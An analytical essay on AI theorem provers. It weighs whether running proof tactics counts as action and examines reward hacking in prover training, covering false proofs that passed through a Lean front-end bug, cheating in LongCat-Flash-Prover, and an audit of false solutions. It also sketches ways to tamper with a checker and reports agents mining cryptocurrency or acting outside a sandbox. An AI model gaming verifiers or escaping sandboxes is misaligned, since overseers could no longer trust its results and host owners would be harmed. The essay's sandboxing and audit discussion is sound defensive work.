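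Running a tactic looks much like reasoning out loud. In the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that wrote to a log file, running the script both tested a proof and changed the disk. Jenkins would count this as one event with two descriptions, so describing it as reasoning does not show that it didn't change the disk. Kim would count two events, but the log file would still have the extra line.

### Where the analogy with a person fails

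All these views start from a person, and a prover differs from a person in several ways that affect the outcome. One is that it is often unclear what would be doing the reasoning. Peacocke distinguishes mental action, which a whole person performs, from mental activity, which can take place in one part of the mind. When your visual system combines color and shape into a single object, that is mental activity, but not an action you perform. In NanoProof, the agent could be the network that proposes tactics or the whole system, including Lean. If it is the whole system, running an ordinary tactic happens inside the agent, like an inference in a person's head.

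Peacocke also holds that a person who acts on an intention sets their own standard of success. If you are reciting a poem in your head and notice a wrong word, you have failed by your own standard. A prover's standard comes from its designers and the checker. The Fermat agents could choose, to some extent, what to attempt next, but they could not choose the final theorem. This difference matters less on a teleological view, where it is enough that the search is organized around a goal, wherever the goal came from.

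A person can consider a plan to delete every file in the office without carrying it out, but a prover usually tries a tactic by running it. This is the most important difference for safety. Even if Strawson were right and every step of a proof search merely happened, the steps could still write to the disk. A search that doesn't write to the disk may still be an action if defenders of mental action are right. Resolving this philosophical dispute therefore would not establish whether nothing outside the prover changes while it searches, which is premise 4 of the answers-only argument.

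### Thinking with the keyboard

People also change their surroundings to make thinking easier. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied this in Tetris, a video game in which shapes of seven kinds fall one at a time. The player can move a shape sideways, rotate it or drop it, and tries to fill complete rows. They recorded the timing of every keystroke by intermediate, advanced and expert players. They also built a program, RoboTetris, based on a standard theory of how people play. The program identifies the shape, chooses a place for it and plans the moves before pressing any keys.

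If Tetris players rotated a shape only to reach the orientation in which they would place it, a shape with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 rotations with equal probability, or 1.5 on average. The players rotated shapes more than that. Sometimes they began within a tenth of a second, before the whole shape was on the screen. These early rotations can reveal hidden parts of a shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players made them more often when they couldn't tell which shape was coming from the visible part and its position.

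Rotating a shape on the screen may also be faster than imagining the result. A physical rotation took as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated 800 to 1,200 milliseconds for a mental one. The estimate came from a pilot experiment with three players, one at each skill level. They saw two shapes side by side at various angles and pressed a button to say whether the shapes matched or were mirror images. They took longer to respond when the angles differed more. This is weak evidence for the exact figures, because there were so few players and because the estimate seems to use whole reaction times, which include looking at both shapes and pressing the button. The mental rotation itself probably took less time.

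Another habit gives clearer evidence. In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the shape to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Experts normally dropped shapes from an average height of 15.65 squares, but after this routine the average was 20.05. The column is harder to judge by eye from higher up. Moving to the wall takes the shape away from where the player wants it, so it makes no sense as a step towards the right position.

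Kirsh and Maglio call a physical action epistemic if its main function is to improve thinking by saving memory or steps, or by reducing errors. A pragmatic action mainly serves to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. They acknowledge that one keystroke can do both, as when rotating a shape into its final orientation also makes it easier for the player to recognize.

Loader (2012) argues in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy* that this overlap points to a problem in the distinction itself. The two terms may not name types of action in the same sense, and "epistemic action" stops being useful if it covers too much. Neth and Müller (2008) trace a similar confusion in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking* to a failure to specify the goal. Rotating a shape in Tetris is a means both of winning and of identifying the shape, so whether we call it pragmatic or epistemic depends on the goal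 we have in mind. If the whole problem is a calculation, every step towards the answer looks epistemic.

### Testing a tactic and tampering with the checker

When a prover runs `rfl` to see whether it closes a goal, it performs an epistemic action on the checker, in Kirsh and Maglio's functional sense, because it makes a change in Lean to get information. If the prover instead ran a script that altered the kernel's memory so that the kernel accepted a false theorem, that would be a pragmatic action, because the change itself, rather than any information gained from it, would produce the verdict.

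A successful `rfl` is both an epistemic and a pragmatic action, since it shows that the tactic works and also finishes the proof. Neth and Müller offer a more exact test, counting an action as epistemic if it serves a goal beyond itself, changes the agent's surroundings, and could be replaced by a change in the agent's own mental state. Running `rfl` meets all three conditions if Lean counts as part of the prover's surroundings and the prover could have predicted the result. Running a calculation too long for any network to predict fails the last condition, though it is still a way to find something out.

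The goal also matters when we classify tampering. Altering the kernel achieves nothing if the goal is a valid proof, but it may be the shortest route if the goal is to have the checker return "accepted". A prover that runs a thousand ordinary tactics behaves the same way under either goal, so we cannot infer from those runs which goal it has. A single attempt to alter the kernel would be much more informative.

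Some forms of cheating involve neither kind of action on the checker. A script might add the theorem as an axiom and then prove it from that axiom. The kernel would work correctly and the host would be unchanged. The answer itself would be deceptive, though anyone who listed the axioms would see what had happened.

We also can't assume that epistemic actions are harmless. The `polyrith` calls that may have overwhelmed a public server were requests for help with a calculation. Breaking into a data center for extra computing power would also be an epistemic action by Kirsh and Maglio's definition.

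### Whose action is a side effect?

Suppose a tactic starts an outside solver, which saves its result in a file called `certificate.txt`. The tactic reads the file and then deletes it. Someone runs a prover in a folder where they already keep an unrelated file with that name. The prover tries the tactic on an arithmetic goal, and the unrelated file is lost. Nobody intended this. Did the prover delete the file, or did the operator, or the person who wrote the tactic?

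In one sense, we can easily say that the tactic deleted the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a fire is active when it burns a log. This sense requires no purpose, so it also covers the calculator that warms the air. The accordion effect requires more, because it starts from an intentional action and extends to its consequences. The operator intentionally started the run, so we can say that the operator accidentally deleted the file by running the prover. The author intentionally wrote the deletion command, and the lost file is a consequence of that too. If the prover intentionally chose the tactic, then the prover also deleted the file by accident.

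We normally stop counting later effects as part of what a person did when someone else's choice comes in between. If a homeowner turns on a light and startles a burglar, who drives off and hits a lamppost, few people would say that the homeowner hit the lamppost. Whether a prover acts therefore affects what we say its operator did. If a prover is only a tool, no one else's choice comes in between, and its side effects are things its operator did, usually without knowing. Someone who denies that provers act should accept this consequence. If provers do act, some of their side effects may be their own doing instead of the operator's.

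Small changes to the case make a large difference:

| How the file disappears | Who specified the deletion | Purpose of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A standard tactic removes a file with the same name as its own | The tactic's author | To remove the solver's output |
| The model writes its own clean-up code and gets the file name wrong | The model | To remove temporary files |
| The model removes a list of banned axioms that the checker consults | The model | To get a proof accepted |

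In the first case, the prover is only weakly linked to the deletion, because it chose a tactic to close a goal and nothing about the file affected that choice. In the second, the model selected the deletion. If it can act intentionally at all, it intentionally deleted a file of that name and accidentally deleted the operator's file, like someone who takes the wrong umbrella from a stand. In the third, the deletion is a pragmatic action and not an accident, although the model may have no information that the list matters to anyone.

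The file is missing in all three cases, but we can tell them apart by changing the conditions, as the teleological account suggests. We could move the operator's list of banned axioms to another folder and run the prover again. In the first case, the prover would try the same tactic and the list would survive. If the prover's next script looked for the list in its new location, we would have good evidence that the deletion was guided rather than accidental. One test would not be conclusive, since a model may search for files for other reasons.

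If the operator restored the lost file and an automatic retry like Harmonic's deleted it again, the prover would have selected the tactic only once. The second deletion would have happened because engineers wrote a rule for repeating requests.

None of this settles who should be held responsible for the loss. A dog owner who leaves the gate open may have to pay for an injury even though it was the dog that bit someone. The operator could have run the prover in an empty folder or a sandbox, and the author could have given the solver's output file a unique name. Either precaution would have saved the file, whether or not the prover counts as having acted.

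## What training on real computers teaches a prover to do

When a prover deletes a file, it may have picked the tactic for a reason unrelated to the deletion, or it may have learned that deleting the file is rewarded. Provers learn such habits in training, which for most of them includes trying a large number of proofs on real computers.

### One round of training

Most provers start out as language models that have learned from existing text, including proofs. Their developers then apply reinforcement learning, with Lean's verdicts as the reward. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025. It has a small version with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a large version with 671 billion. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe rounds of training with these steps:

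1. Choose 256 theorems that the model finds difficult but can sometimes prove.
2. Have the model write 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, 8,192 in total.
3. Run the candidates in Lean, and give each one a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.
4. Adjust the network so that it becomes more likely to write the candidates that did better than others for the same theorem.

The next round starts from the adjusted network. Early in training, the developers also penalized proofs that left out lemmas the model had planned, so the reward did not come from Lean alone.

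Step 4 uses a group-relative reward, which compares each candidate with the rest of its group. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write it as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for candidate i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result, Aᵢ, is the candidate's advantage. Training makes scripts with a positive advantage more likely and scripts with a negative one less likely.

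Suppose Lean accepts 8 of the 32 candidates. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each accepted candidate has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Accepted, out of 32 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
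| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |

If Lean accepts all the candidates or none of them, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for theorems of moderate difficulty. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained two existing provers, keeping only theorems that the starting model proved in an eighth to a half of its attempts. This left about 3,800 theorems for one prover and 1,700 for the other.

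A candidate proof gets the largest advantage when it succeeds and all the others fail. This helps a prover learn new techniques from rare successes. But a false proof that gets past the checker receives the same large advantage if the model cannot otherwise prove the theorem.

### The machines involved

Training uses graphics processors for the neural network and ordinary processors for Lean, on separate machines in NanoProof's case. Disks store logs and copies of the model. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) describe one common component, the Kimina Lean Server, which checks proofs in bulk for training and tree search. It keeps several Lean processes running and accepts complete scripts over HTTP. For each script, it reports whether compilation succeeded, along with any error messages and uses of the placeholder `sorry`.

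A process that stays running can check one candidate after another. If a candidate leaves a file on the host, the file may still be there when the process checks the next one, unless someone has arranged to remove it.

Some provers also use Lean while they are reasoning. In Ji and colleagues' system, whenever the model writes a piece of Lean code, Lean runs it immediately, and the system adds the result to the text before the model continues. During training, the model made 24 attempts at each theorem, and the share of problems on which it called Lean rose to nearly all of them. Training therefore taught this prover to use another program more often, as its developers wanted. The reward may not have been the only cause, because the prompts also encouraged the model to check its work.

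### Which effects the reward strengthens

The group-relative formula contains only rewards, with no term for files, network connections or electricity costs. If a script changes the host, the change systematically affects what the model learns only if it affects a reward.

Kim and Yun explain that the basic method gives every token in a script the same advantage. So if Lean accepts a proof that also writes to a log file, training reinforces the logging code as much as the tactic that proved the theorem.

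This need not make the logging code more common over time. Suppose again that Lean accepts 8 of 32 candidates, and that 4 of the 32 contain the same stray line. If the line has no bearing on success, we would expect Lean to accept one of those four. The advantages of the four scripts then add up to

1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0

and the line gets no net push. In another group Lean might accept two of the four by luck, for a total of 2.31. In a third group it might accept none, for a total of −2.31. Over many theorems these accidents tend to cancel out. The line could still become somewhat more or less common by chance, but the reward does not keep pushing it in one direction.

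Kim and Yun's method changes this a little by scoring each tactic as well as rewarding the whole proof. When a proof fails, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the failing tactic and everything after it get another, so that sound steps still earn credit. But a line that writes a file usually raises no error, so it could earn that credit without bringing the proof any closer. The method improved one prover's results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F from 55.9% to 57.1%, with 32 attempts per problem.

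Training can teach a prover to avoid some harmful side effects on the host, because some of them affect the reward. The most common is delay. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds. Under such a limit, a script that starts a slow solver is more likely to fail, so training discourages it even if nobody was thinking about the load on the machine. A script that filled the disk and crashed Lean would also lose its reward.

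Training compares candidates within a group, so it could reward a script for making the others fail. Suppose all 32 candidates share a machine, and one of the 8 successful scripts uses so much processing power that the other 7 run out of time. Its advantage rises from 1.73 to 5.57. If it instead left behind a file that helped 8 more candidates succeed, its advantage would fall to 1. This is only arithmetic, not evidence that any prover slows down other candidates. For training to strengthen this behavior, the model would first have to write such a script by chance, and the candidates would have to run side by side.

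### A definition of agency based on adaptation

We can distinguish more precisely between an effect that training selects for and one that is incidental. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

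Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

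A mouse has a 0.3 chance of finding cheese if it goes left and a higher chance if it goes right. If the experimenters swap the two probabilities, a mouse that discovers this over repeated trials will start going left. The mouse therefore counts as an agent, and the cheese is its goal. The mouse also leaves footprints, but it would choose the same way if they faded faster, so its effect on the floor is incidental.

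A thermostat is a harder case. By this definition it is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once training ends, because nothing updates the policy any more.

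To apply this to a prover, we can imagine two changes. In the first, Lean's verdicts change, for example because a new version no longer accepts a popular tactic. In the second, the verdicts stay the same, but some scripts write a stray file to a different folder.

| System | Response to different verdicts | Response to a different folder |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Produces a prover that writes different scripts | Produces much the same prover |
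| Frozen prover that writes one script per theorem | None | None |
| Frozen prover in a search that reads Lean's results | Tries other tactics as the results come in | None |

The training process is an agent with respect to the verdict but not with respect to the file. Because two training runs will differ a little anyway, a real experiment would have to compare several runs before and after each change.

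The frozen prover that writes a single script is like the thermostat. It would keep using the popular tactic, and Lean would keep rejecting the result.

The search is harder to classify. When it tries another tactic after an error, it may be applying the same policy to new information rather than changing its policy. But we could also treat the whole search as one system whose one decision is the script it returns, and that decision would change if Lean's verdicts worked differently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model contains any agents may depend on its level of detail.

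Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually change what they do when told that their actions will have different consequences. A large language model told in its prompt that a tactic no longer works may also switch to another, without any change to its network. A "frozen" prover may therefore still be able to adapt.

The result also depends on which variables we include. If we leave the host's files out of the model, no experiment on the model can reveal an influence on them. Leaving out the verdict causes a different mistake. The prover described earlier deletes a list of banned axioms to get a proof accepted. If the reward program reads such a list from a folder that candidates can change, moving the list will change what training produces. From a model with the list but not the verdict, we would conclude that the list itself was the target of training, when it mattered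 only because of its effect on the reward.

In that arrangement, training tends to reinforce the deletion. If the prover can't access the list, the same deletion command doesn't increase the reward. To find out which effects training reinforces, we need to know how both the reward program and the prover work.

Kenton and colleagues' test does not distinguish honest proving from cheating, because training influences the verdict whether it produces valid proofs or false proofs that Lean fails to catch. To tell them apart, we would have to repair Lean without changing how it treats valid proofs, and then see whether training produces something different.

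### Proofs that passed because of a Lean error

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gave an early example of why the difference matters. PutnamBench contained 658 competition problems at the time, and the large version solved 49 of them. The small version solved 13 that the large one missed, for a total of 62. It solved these by writing proofs directly, without first reasoning in words. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems this way, compared with 11 when it reasoned first. Ren and colleagues at first presented this as "skill discovery" through reinforcement learning. They noticed that the small model often used certain functions for the sizes of sets that did not appear in the large model's proofs.

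Rute (2025) explained on the Lean community's chat in May that at least three of the published proofs were invalid. One was for a miniF2F problem, and the other two were among the small model's solutions to PutnamBench. Each contained a gap that Lean would normally report, but a bug in its front end, which processes a script before the kernel checks the result, could prevent the report under certain conditions. The kernel never received these proofs, so it did not wrongly accept them. The developers had relied on the front end's messages and took the absence of a warning to mean that a proof was valid.

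Lean's developers have since fixed the error, which *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces to versions before 4.20.0. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the error may explain why the small model beat the large one on some problems, since only the small model might have learned to exploit it.

That explanation is plausible, but the published proofs cannot establish it. Both versions went through reinforcement learning, so rewarding proofs that Lean accepts was not enough on its own to produce the habit. The small model also learned from scripts written by other models and could have picked up part of the habit from them. Training the same model again with a corrected reward would give better evidence.

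*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes something close to this experiment on another prover. At first the reward program checked only that a script compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else around the theorem, and it began to produce large numbers of fake proofs that passed these checks. The developers then wrote a program that breaks each script into its parts and looks for signs of cheating, added it to the reward, and restarted training from step 80.

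Cheating fell sharply in the new run. The developers also took one version of the model from step 100 of the original run and another from step 96 of the corrected run, and had both write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The original version was good at writing cheating proofs that passed the old checks. The corrected version produced a larger share of valid proofs. When the relation between scripts and rewards changed, training produced a different policy, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires. This is much stronger evidence that the reward drove the cheating than a collection of false proofs would be.

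Training can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so a prover that never writes a script that exploits a given loophole will not learn to exploit it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore goes too far in concluding from such cases that provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

Each of these false proofs earned its reward through the script's text and how the checking software handled it, not through a side effect such as deleting a file or contacting another computer. The cases show that training can teach a prover to influence the verdict without proving the theorem. Whether training would also teach a prover to change the host computer depends on whether such changes can improve the verdict.

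### The audit of August 2026

In August 2026, Bodla and Yang studied a search that relies on the same faulty signal, using three provers with no further training. They gave the language model three jobs: suggesting the next step of a proof plan in ordinary language, rating that suggestion, and writing complete Lean proofs based on the plan. The search adds the fraction of proofs that compile in Lean to the rating, and uses the total to decide which part of the plan to develop next. It never shows Lean's error messages to the model.

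With the smallest budget on PutnamBench, the search made four passes, considered four suggestions in each, and wrote two proofs for each suggestion, 32 in all. If one of the two proofs for a suggestion compiled, Lean's part of the reward rose from 0 to 0.5, whether or not the proof was valid. The search could therefore favor parts of the plan that led to false proofs, but this effect would end with the search, which didn't change the network.

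To find false proofs, Bodla and Yang had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. When a script contains a gap, Lean fills it with a special axiom, which shows up in this list even when the usual warning is missing. They found such proofs from only one of the three provers, the small DeepSeek model, and only on PutnamBench:

| Method | Proofs written per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
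|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With 128 proofs per problem, the tree search produced 19 false solutions, compared with 8 from independent attempts. But the search also found far more valid solutions, and the audit removed almost the same share of solutions from both methods, so the higher count does not show that searching for reward made the prover cheat more. With 32 proofs per problem, the search had a higher share of false solutions, but reclassifying two or three problems would close most of that gap. Each figure comes from a single run through the collection. Bodla and Yang do not blame the search for the false proofs, though they say it could increase their number in a model that already tends to produce them.

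The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, had access to the same version of Lean, with the same error. The audit found no proof of this kind from either prover on any of the four collections. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that provers find every loophole.

The DeepSeek model sometimes wrote similar scripts for problems outside PutnamBench, but none of them led Lean to accept a false proof. On one physics collection, the pattern appeared in scripts for only one of 200 problems, and none of those scripts compiled. Bodla and Yang suggest that the model lacked the knowledge of formalized physics needed to write the surrounding code correctly. The failed scripts also fit the comparison with a thermostat, because a network that training has stopped updating can repeat a pattern where it has no benefit.

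The audit detects proofs that depend on the special axiom for gaps, but it does not check whether a formal theorem matches what people intended, and it depends on Lean reporting the axioms correctly. Still, in the worst case it removed 19 of 44 apparent solutions using information already available in Lean, and a reward based on that information would have given those 19 no credit.

### Specialized provers and general models

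The small DeepSeek model is a specialized prover that receives a theorem and writes Lean code. Ji and colleagues' prover can also call a tool, but only Lean. Such systems may be able to write Lean programs that affect the host, but their training gives them little reason to. Most of their reward depends on whether Lean accepts their proofs, and opening a network connection rarely helps to prove a theorem.

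A general model may learn to prove theorems alongside other tasks, such as fixing software, searching the web or managing files. Its reward for those other tasks often depends on changing the computer it works on. For example, a model that installs a missing program and then passes the tests gets a higher reward than one that stops when the program is missing.

| | Specialized prover | General model |
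|---|---|---|
| What it writes | Mostly Lean code | Lean code, system commands, messages and other programs |
| Source of reward | Mostly Lean's verdict | Results of many different tasks |
| Effects on the host that training strengthens | Those that improve Lean's verdict | Those that improve the result of any task |

A general model working on a theorem can have habits from tasks unrelated to proofs. For example, an earlier task may have rewarded installing software, even if Lean's verdict on the theorem does not. To predict what the model will do during a proof search, we would need to know about all of its training.

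OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about distances between points in the plane, also acted outside its sandbox on a different task. This doesn't mean the model did anything similar while working on the conjecture. But a model with a strong record in mathematics may still exceed its limits on other tasks, and we can't treat a general model as a specialized prover just because someone has given it a theorem to prove.

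General models can also do things during training that their reward does not explain. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME, confirms that during reinforcement learning the agent made unauthorized network connections and mined cryptocurrency, although it was not asked to do either and its tasks did not require it. The group-relative formula predicts which habits training will steadily reinforce, but it gives no reason for training to have strengthened this activity if it never improved a reward. The activity might have come from the model's earlier learning, from rewards on other tasks, or from chance.

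### The argument from training

Someone might use these facts to argue as follows:

1. Developers train provers on real computers.
2. Anything that learns on a real computer learns to act on that computer.
3. So a prover acts when it searches for a proof.

Premise 2 is false, because we can't infer what a system's training aims at from the hardware it trains on. A network that learns to recognize cats in photographs trains on the same kinds of graphics processor as a prover. It uses electricity, occupies memory and may fill a disk with saved copies of itself, but it learns only to label photographs.

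Suppose we take Lean out of the training and instead reward the prover based on a second network's predictions of whether Lean would accept each script. The prover could still learn to write false proofs that the second network wrongly predicts Lean would accept, even though no script ever runs. So a prover doesn't need to run scripts to learn to exploit the system that scores it, and one that runs millions of them can still learn to affect only the verdict.

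A stronger argument concerns the reward instead of the location:

1. Training strengthens whatever raises the measured reward, if the model does it often enough for training to pick it up.
2. In some training setups, a script can raise the measured reward by changing something on the host.
3. So in those setups, training can teach a prover to change the host for the sake of the reward.

The experiment on LongCat-Flash-Prover supports premise 1. Premise 2 depends on the setup, and one can check it by looking at what the reward program reads and what the candidate scripts can alter. It is true if a script can edit the list of banned axioms or the record of results, or if scripts compete for processing time under a strict limit. If the reward program runs on a separate machine and receives only finished proof terms, a script may have nothing useful to change on the machine where it runs.

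This argument has a narrower conclusion than the first one. It covers only what training can teach in some setups, and a particular prover may not have learned it. But where the conclusion holds, it establishes more than the fact that Lean runs arbitrary code does. A stray log file shows only that a search had an effect. If a prover edits the record of results because such edits earned rewards in training, the effect helps explain why the prover wrote the script.

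Someone could accept this and still deny that the prover acts. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is the training process, and the frozen prover only carries out what that process selected, as a thermostat carries out its designers' plan. This is a reasonable description of a small prover that writes one script and stops. It fits less well when the prover uses Lean's replies to detect a failed edit and try another, because the search then adapts to the host as it runs. The description also gives the computer's owner little reassurance, because the frozen prover can keep editing the record after training ends.

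## Sandboxes for proving environments

The owner of a computer can limit what a prover's scripts can access, whatever the prover learned in training. Lean's manual bases its advice about such limits on the distinction between honest and malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, but it has no code whose only purpose is to get around the system, such as code that uses the debugging option to make Lean skip the kernel. A malicious attempt is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer.

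The manual defines the honest and malicious classes by purpose, but it puts AI-generated proofs in the malicious class only because nobody has reviewed them. Hospitals follow a similar rule when they handle every blood sample as if it were infectious. Someone who reviews a prover's script and finds nothing wrong can move it to the honest class without changing the script.

### Four levels of checking

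The manual describes four checks, in increasing order of strictness:

| Check | What it establishes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of the statement | A gap or false axiom in an earlier theorem that the proof uses |
| `#print axioms` | The proof and everything it uses rest only on the axioms listed | A metaprogram that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
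| `lean4checker` | The kernel accepts the proofs stored in the compiled files | A malformed compiled file, or a script that compromised the computer during the build |
| `comparator` | The kernel accepts an exported proof of a trusted statement | A flaw in the sandbox, an error shared by every kernel used, or a mistake in the trusted statement |

Only comparator puts the candidate's code in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, a script that tampered with Lean during the build could also tamper with the checks that follow.

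The manual for Lean 4.30 called comparator necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes or work with "unaligned AI". Lean's current manual recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, which by its definition includes every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

### How comparator checks a proof

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built comparator for a series of competitions in which AI systems solve mathematical problems. Someone who wants a proof writes the theorem's statement in a file called the challenge, leaving a gap for the proof. The prover supplies another file, the solution, which repeats the statement and proves it. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, sets out the process:

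1. Lean builds the challenge inside a sandbox.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the resulting definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. Lean builds and exports the solution in the same way. This is the only step in which the prover's tactics run.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that everything used in the theorem's statement is the same in both exports. A solution can't make the theorem easier by redefining "prime number", for example.
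5. Comparator checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. Lean's kernel checks the exported solution. The user can also have nanoda check it, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust.

During the build, a script can read the entire file system but can write only to the project's build folder and to `/dev`, a system folder through which programs access devices. Suppose a prover submits the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that adds a line to `proofs.log`. Lean can't open the file for writing, so the tactic fails, and the proof fails with it. If the prover removes the logging code, comparator accepts the theorem, with the same proof term that the original script would have produced.

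Comparator exports the proofs because Lean's compiled files are risky to read. Lean loads them straight into memory, and an attacker could construct one that damages the program reading it. The export program therefore reads them inside the sandbox.

The kernel check in step 6 needs no sandbox, according to the documentation. At worst, the kernel accepts a proof it should reject, which a sandbox would not prevent.

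### What comparator takes for granted

Comparator's guarantee depends on several assumptions, which its documentation and Lean's manual list:

- The challenge, the files it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, where it could have altered the challenge.
- The user is not running comparator from an account with special privileges.
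- Comparator itself, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware work correctly.
- At least one of the kernels used is right about the proof.
- Lean's logic is sound.
- The trusted statement means what people think it means.

The sandbox is a Linux program called landrun. Comparator's recommended command also blocks one type of connection between programs on the same computer, because landrun has a weakness there that Linux 7.1 will fix. A user can avoid relying on landrun by obtaining a solution that is already built, but then the tactics have run on another computer, which also needs protection.

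There are good mathematical reasons to trust Lean's logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on a type theory closely related to Lean's. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into type theory, and type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore give a contradiction in the strengthened set theory.

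The trusted statement can be a bigger problem. Buzzard describes on Xena a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets a, b and c be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake might make a theorem trivial to prove.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Anyone who used this statement as a challenge would import AI-written code into the file that comparator requires them to trust.

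A prover can also exploit a question that leaves something to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks for a statement P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if P is. The questioner wants P to be "true" or "false", but a prover could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this answer, so its documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution supplies a definition.

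### SafeVerify and lake check

Another tool, *SafeVerify*, makes similar comparisons but leaves sandboxing to the user. It runs the compiled versions of a trusted file and a submission through the kernel again, then compares their statements and checks the axioms. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it for some submissions.

SafeVerify does not check for code that changes files during compilation, according to its documentation, which suggests compiling the submission in a sandbox first. The submission's tactics have already run by the time SafeVerify starts.

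In October 2026, Lean 4.35 added the `lake check` command. According to de Moura, it exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The whole process runs in a sandbox unless the user adds `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. The `--paranoid` option runs four more kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption. Comparator tests a submission against someone else's statement, while `lake check` makes it easier for people to recheck their own projects.

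### Damage to the host and false proofs

A script can go wrong by affecting the host or by getting a false theorem accepted. Either can happen without the other:

| | The kernel's verdict is correct | The kernel accepts a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Host unchanged** | An ordinary proof | A proof term that exploits a kernel bug |
| **Host changed** | The proof that writes to a log file | A script that alters the kernel's memory |

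A sandbox mainly protects the host from changes, while an independent kernel protects against false proofs. These defenses overlap when a script interferes with the checker to get a false proof accepted. Two errors that became known in July 2026 illustrate the difference between the defenses.

Patrick Hulin found one of these flaws with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* explains that a metaprogram could exploit it only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was safe because it runs the metaprogram in one process and checks the exported proof in another. A script that shares a process with the kernel already has more direct ways to cheat.

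The other error required no contact with the running kernel, because a false proof could survive the export and the kernel would then accept it in a separate process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that this error "can be exploited even when using comparator". Restricting files or network connections would not have helped, because the attack was in the proof itself. Lean's developers learned of the error from a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

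### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number. If the number is even, we halve it, and if it is odd, we triple it and add 1. Then we repeat the step with the result. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, open for nearly a century, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement, the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture too. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

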